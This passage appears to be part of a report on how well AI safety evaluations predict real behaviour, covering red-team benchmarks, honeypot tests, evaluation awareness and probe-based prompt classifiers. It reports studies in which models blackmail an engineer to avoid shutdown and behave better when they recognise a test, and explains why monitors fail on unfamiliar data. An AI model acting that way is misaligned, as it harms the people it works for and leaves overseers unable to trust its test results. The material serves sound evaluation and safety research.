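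A closer match between tasks seems to help. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests agents on tasks that involve images. Its model rankings correlated at 0.67, 0.59 and 0.44 with those from three general benchmarks. Across 12 models, the ranking on its spatial planning questions correlated at 0.895 with the ranking on an interactive test of physical tasks. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of a closer match, because the spatial result is one of several pairings and the general benchmarks were cut to 150 to 250 questions each, which adds noise and tends to lower correlations.

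### Red-team benchmarks and real attacks

Safety testers often use red-team benchmarks, fixed lists of harmful requests that a model should refuse. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two of the best known, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the user queries. A measure based on meaning gave 0.19 and 0.055.

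Some of this gap is unsurprising, because people ask chatbots about everything from recipes to tax returns, and two random queries would also have little in common. More importantly, these benchmarks test resistance to attack, so they should resemble real attacks rather than ordinary queries, and the two may look nothing alike. Kaur makes this point herself and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with.

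Matching the safety test to ordinary traffic would make the test worse. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations with the company's assistant is an attempt to trick it into paying a false refund. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one such attempt, so an assistant that gave in every time would still fail in only about 0.01% of conversations.

By the distances Kaur used, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as from ordinary queries, so real attacks, the missing target, can't be very close to both.

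Even if the prompts are the right kind, their number limits what a perfect score can show. A model that responds harmfully to a share p of such prompts will pass all n independent ones with probability (1 − p)^n. AdvBench, for example, has 520 prompts.

| True rate of harmful responses | Chance of a perfect score on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
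| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |

A perfect score on AdvBench rules out a failure rate above about 0.57%, with 95% confidence, on prompts like AdvBench's. The true limit is higher because many benchmark prompts come from the same templates and so aren't independent. Without some link between the benchmark and real attacks, the score sets no limit on harm in use.

Skilled attackers who adapt to the model's answers can provide more evidence with fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of 9. If it would also have succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, they fall by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate alone therefore does not make a red team's failure reassuring. (A campaign of a hundred attempts counts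 as one trial, because each attempt builds on the last.)

Testers also need attacks that the developers did not train against. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of attacks by other AI models, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Testing on that half resembles holding out a whole source domain. Comparisons with older models on this set are less informative, because OpenAI had the attackers write prompts that would defeat its earlier models. Those models would score badly even if Astra were no safer than they are against new attacks.

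### Training on cases like the test

A safety test loses much of its value when training data resemble it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* with three "honeypot" tests, fictional dilemmas in which a model can achieve its goal by doing something wrong. In one, it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained it further on various datasets. The table gives the size of each dataset in tokens (words or parts of words).

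| Added training data | Size | Misbehaviour on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

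The last two models have equally good results in the table. But training on dilemmas like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall misbehaviour score on the audits, although its training data were much less like the honeypots.

In the terms used for the company's classifier, the honeypots began as a new domain and became almost a source domain. A score of 1% was then mainly evidence that the model had learned to handle honeypots. The honeypots were still a new domain for the model trained on advice, so the same score was better evidence of how that model would behave in other situations.

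Other broad training also transferred. In one experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But broad training was not enough by itself. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate on the honeypots was 19% instead of about 1%.

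The experiments come from one developer and mostly used two sizes of model. The audits, too, cover a finite list of situations.

### Models that recognise a test

The company could train a classifier to distinguish its test messages from live ones. A capable language model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use without a classifier, and it may behave differently as a result.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases and 0.2% of cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.92%, less than half the real rate. If the next version recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 0.38%, so the new version would look much safer without behaving any better in use.

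Developers have for some time reported signs that language models recognize tests. According to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced comments that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe but said its tests urgently needed to be more realistic.

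The AI news site Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, mentioned evaluation in its written reasoning much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may notice tests even more often than the transcripts show. Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about whether Astra is aligned. OpenAI also lists Astra's awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment results.

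Replaying real conversations avoids much of the problem, because the inputs contain few clues that they are part of a test. Williams and colleagues found that models mentioned being evaluated about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and far more often in traditional tests. In a simulation OpenAI ran on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is better evidence than invented dilemmas would provide, at least for the kind of work OpenAI's staff do, but it does not cover customers who use the model for other purposes or try to misuse it.

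Looking inside a model is not yet a reliable way to detect whether it recognizes a test. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) trained probes to tell tests from real use. The standard probes classified more than 94% of real-use prompts laid out like a benchmark as tests, so they had mostly learned the layout. Probes trained on pairs that separated layout from context did learn to tell tests from real use.

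### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar data

A company with a language-model assistant might also screen incoming messages for attempts to manipulate the assistant. As with detecting abuse, random splits can mislead in this classification task. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets with 105,000 examples. On activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, a probe had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

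The probes could often have predicted a prompt's label by recognising which dataset it came from. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A separate classifier identified the dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. The pneumonia network could have used hospitals as a similar shortcut. But the shortcut can't explain the whole gap in accuracy, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both classes.

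The pooled AUC of 0.912 may be slightly too low because it compares scores from probes trained on different data, and a score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. The accuracy drops on individual datasets avoid this problem. They ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 points on the six datasets with official test sets, so the average drop is a poor guide to the drop on the next unfamiliar source.

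The choice of probe can also depend on how the data are split. In *Geometry-Lite* (2026), a simple method based on class averages had an AUC 0.043 below more heavily optimised probes when training and test data came from the same seven benchmarks. When each benchmark was held out in turn, the simple method matched the better of those probes, with an AUC of 0.889. *Latent Undertow* (2026) held out each of 29 datasets and found that the ranking of the probes changed from one dataset to the next.

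Probes can fail completely on more distant data. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) trained probes on datasets about breaking rules and tested them on datasets about unsafe content, then did the reverse. The average AUCs were 0.552 and 0.476, about the same as guessing. The two groups of datasets define a violation differently, so the task had changed as well as the domain. Some probes had AUCs of about 0.3 on violations in finance and law, which means they tended to rank acceptable texts as more suspicious than real violations.

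### What standard benchmarks do well

Standard benchmarks give every model the same questions, and outsiders can repeat the comparison. They could not repeat one based on private logs, because OpenAI, for example, cannot hand its users' conversations to Anthropic or to an academic group. Benchmarks are also easier to run. Anyone with access to a model can run AdvBench's 520 prompts, while Bean and colleagues needed 1,298 people to study ten scenarios. A perfect score on a few hundred prompts is evidence that a fault occurs in less than 1% of responses to prompts of that kind.

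Stress tests are most valuable for rare harms. Suppose one conversation in a million includes a request for help with a biological weapon. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing none. With a benchmark of 400 such requests, the developer can estimate how often the model helps when someone asks, but has to estimate separately how often people will ask. Williams and colleagues likewise see replayed conversations as an addition to stress tests rather than a replacement.

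For its support assistant, the company could use public benchmarks to rule out weak models and those that readily help with harmful requests. It could then replay a few hundred recent chats through the remaining models, using the real instructions and a copy of the order records, and have support staff grade the replies against company policy. People who had no part in building the assistant should try to trick it into paying false refund claims. The last step would be a limited trial with customers, which is needed because replayed chats can't show whether people understand the answers and get their problems solved.
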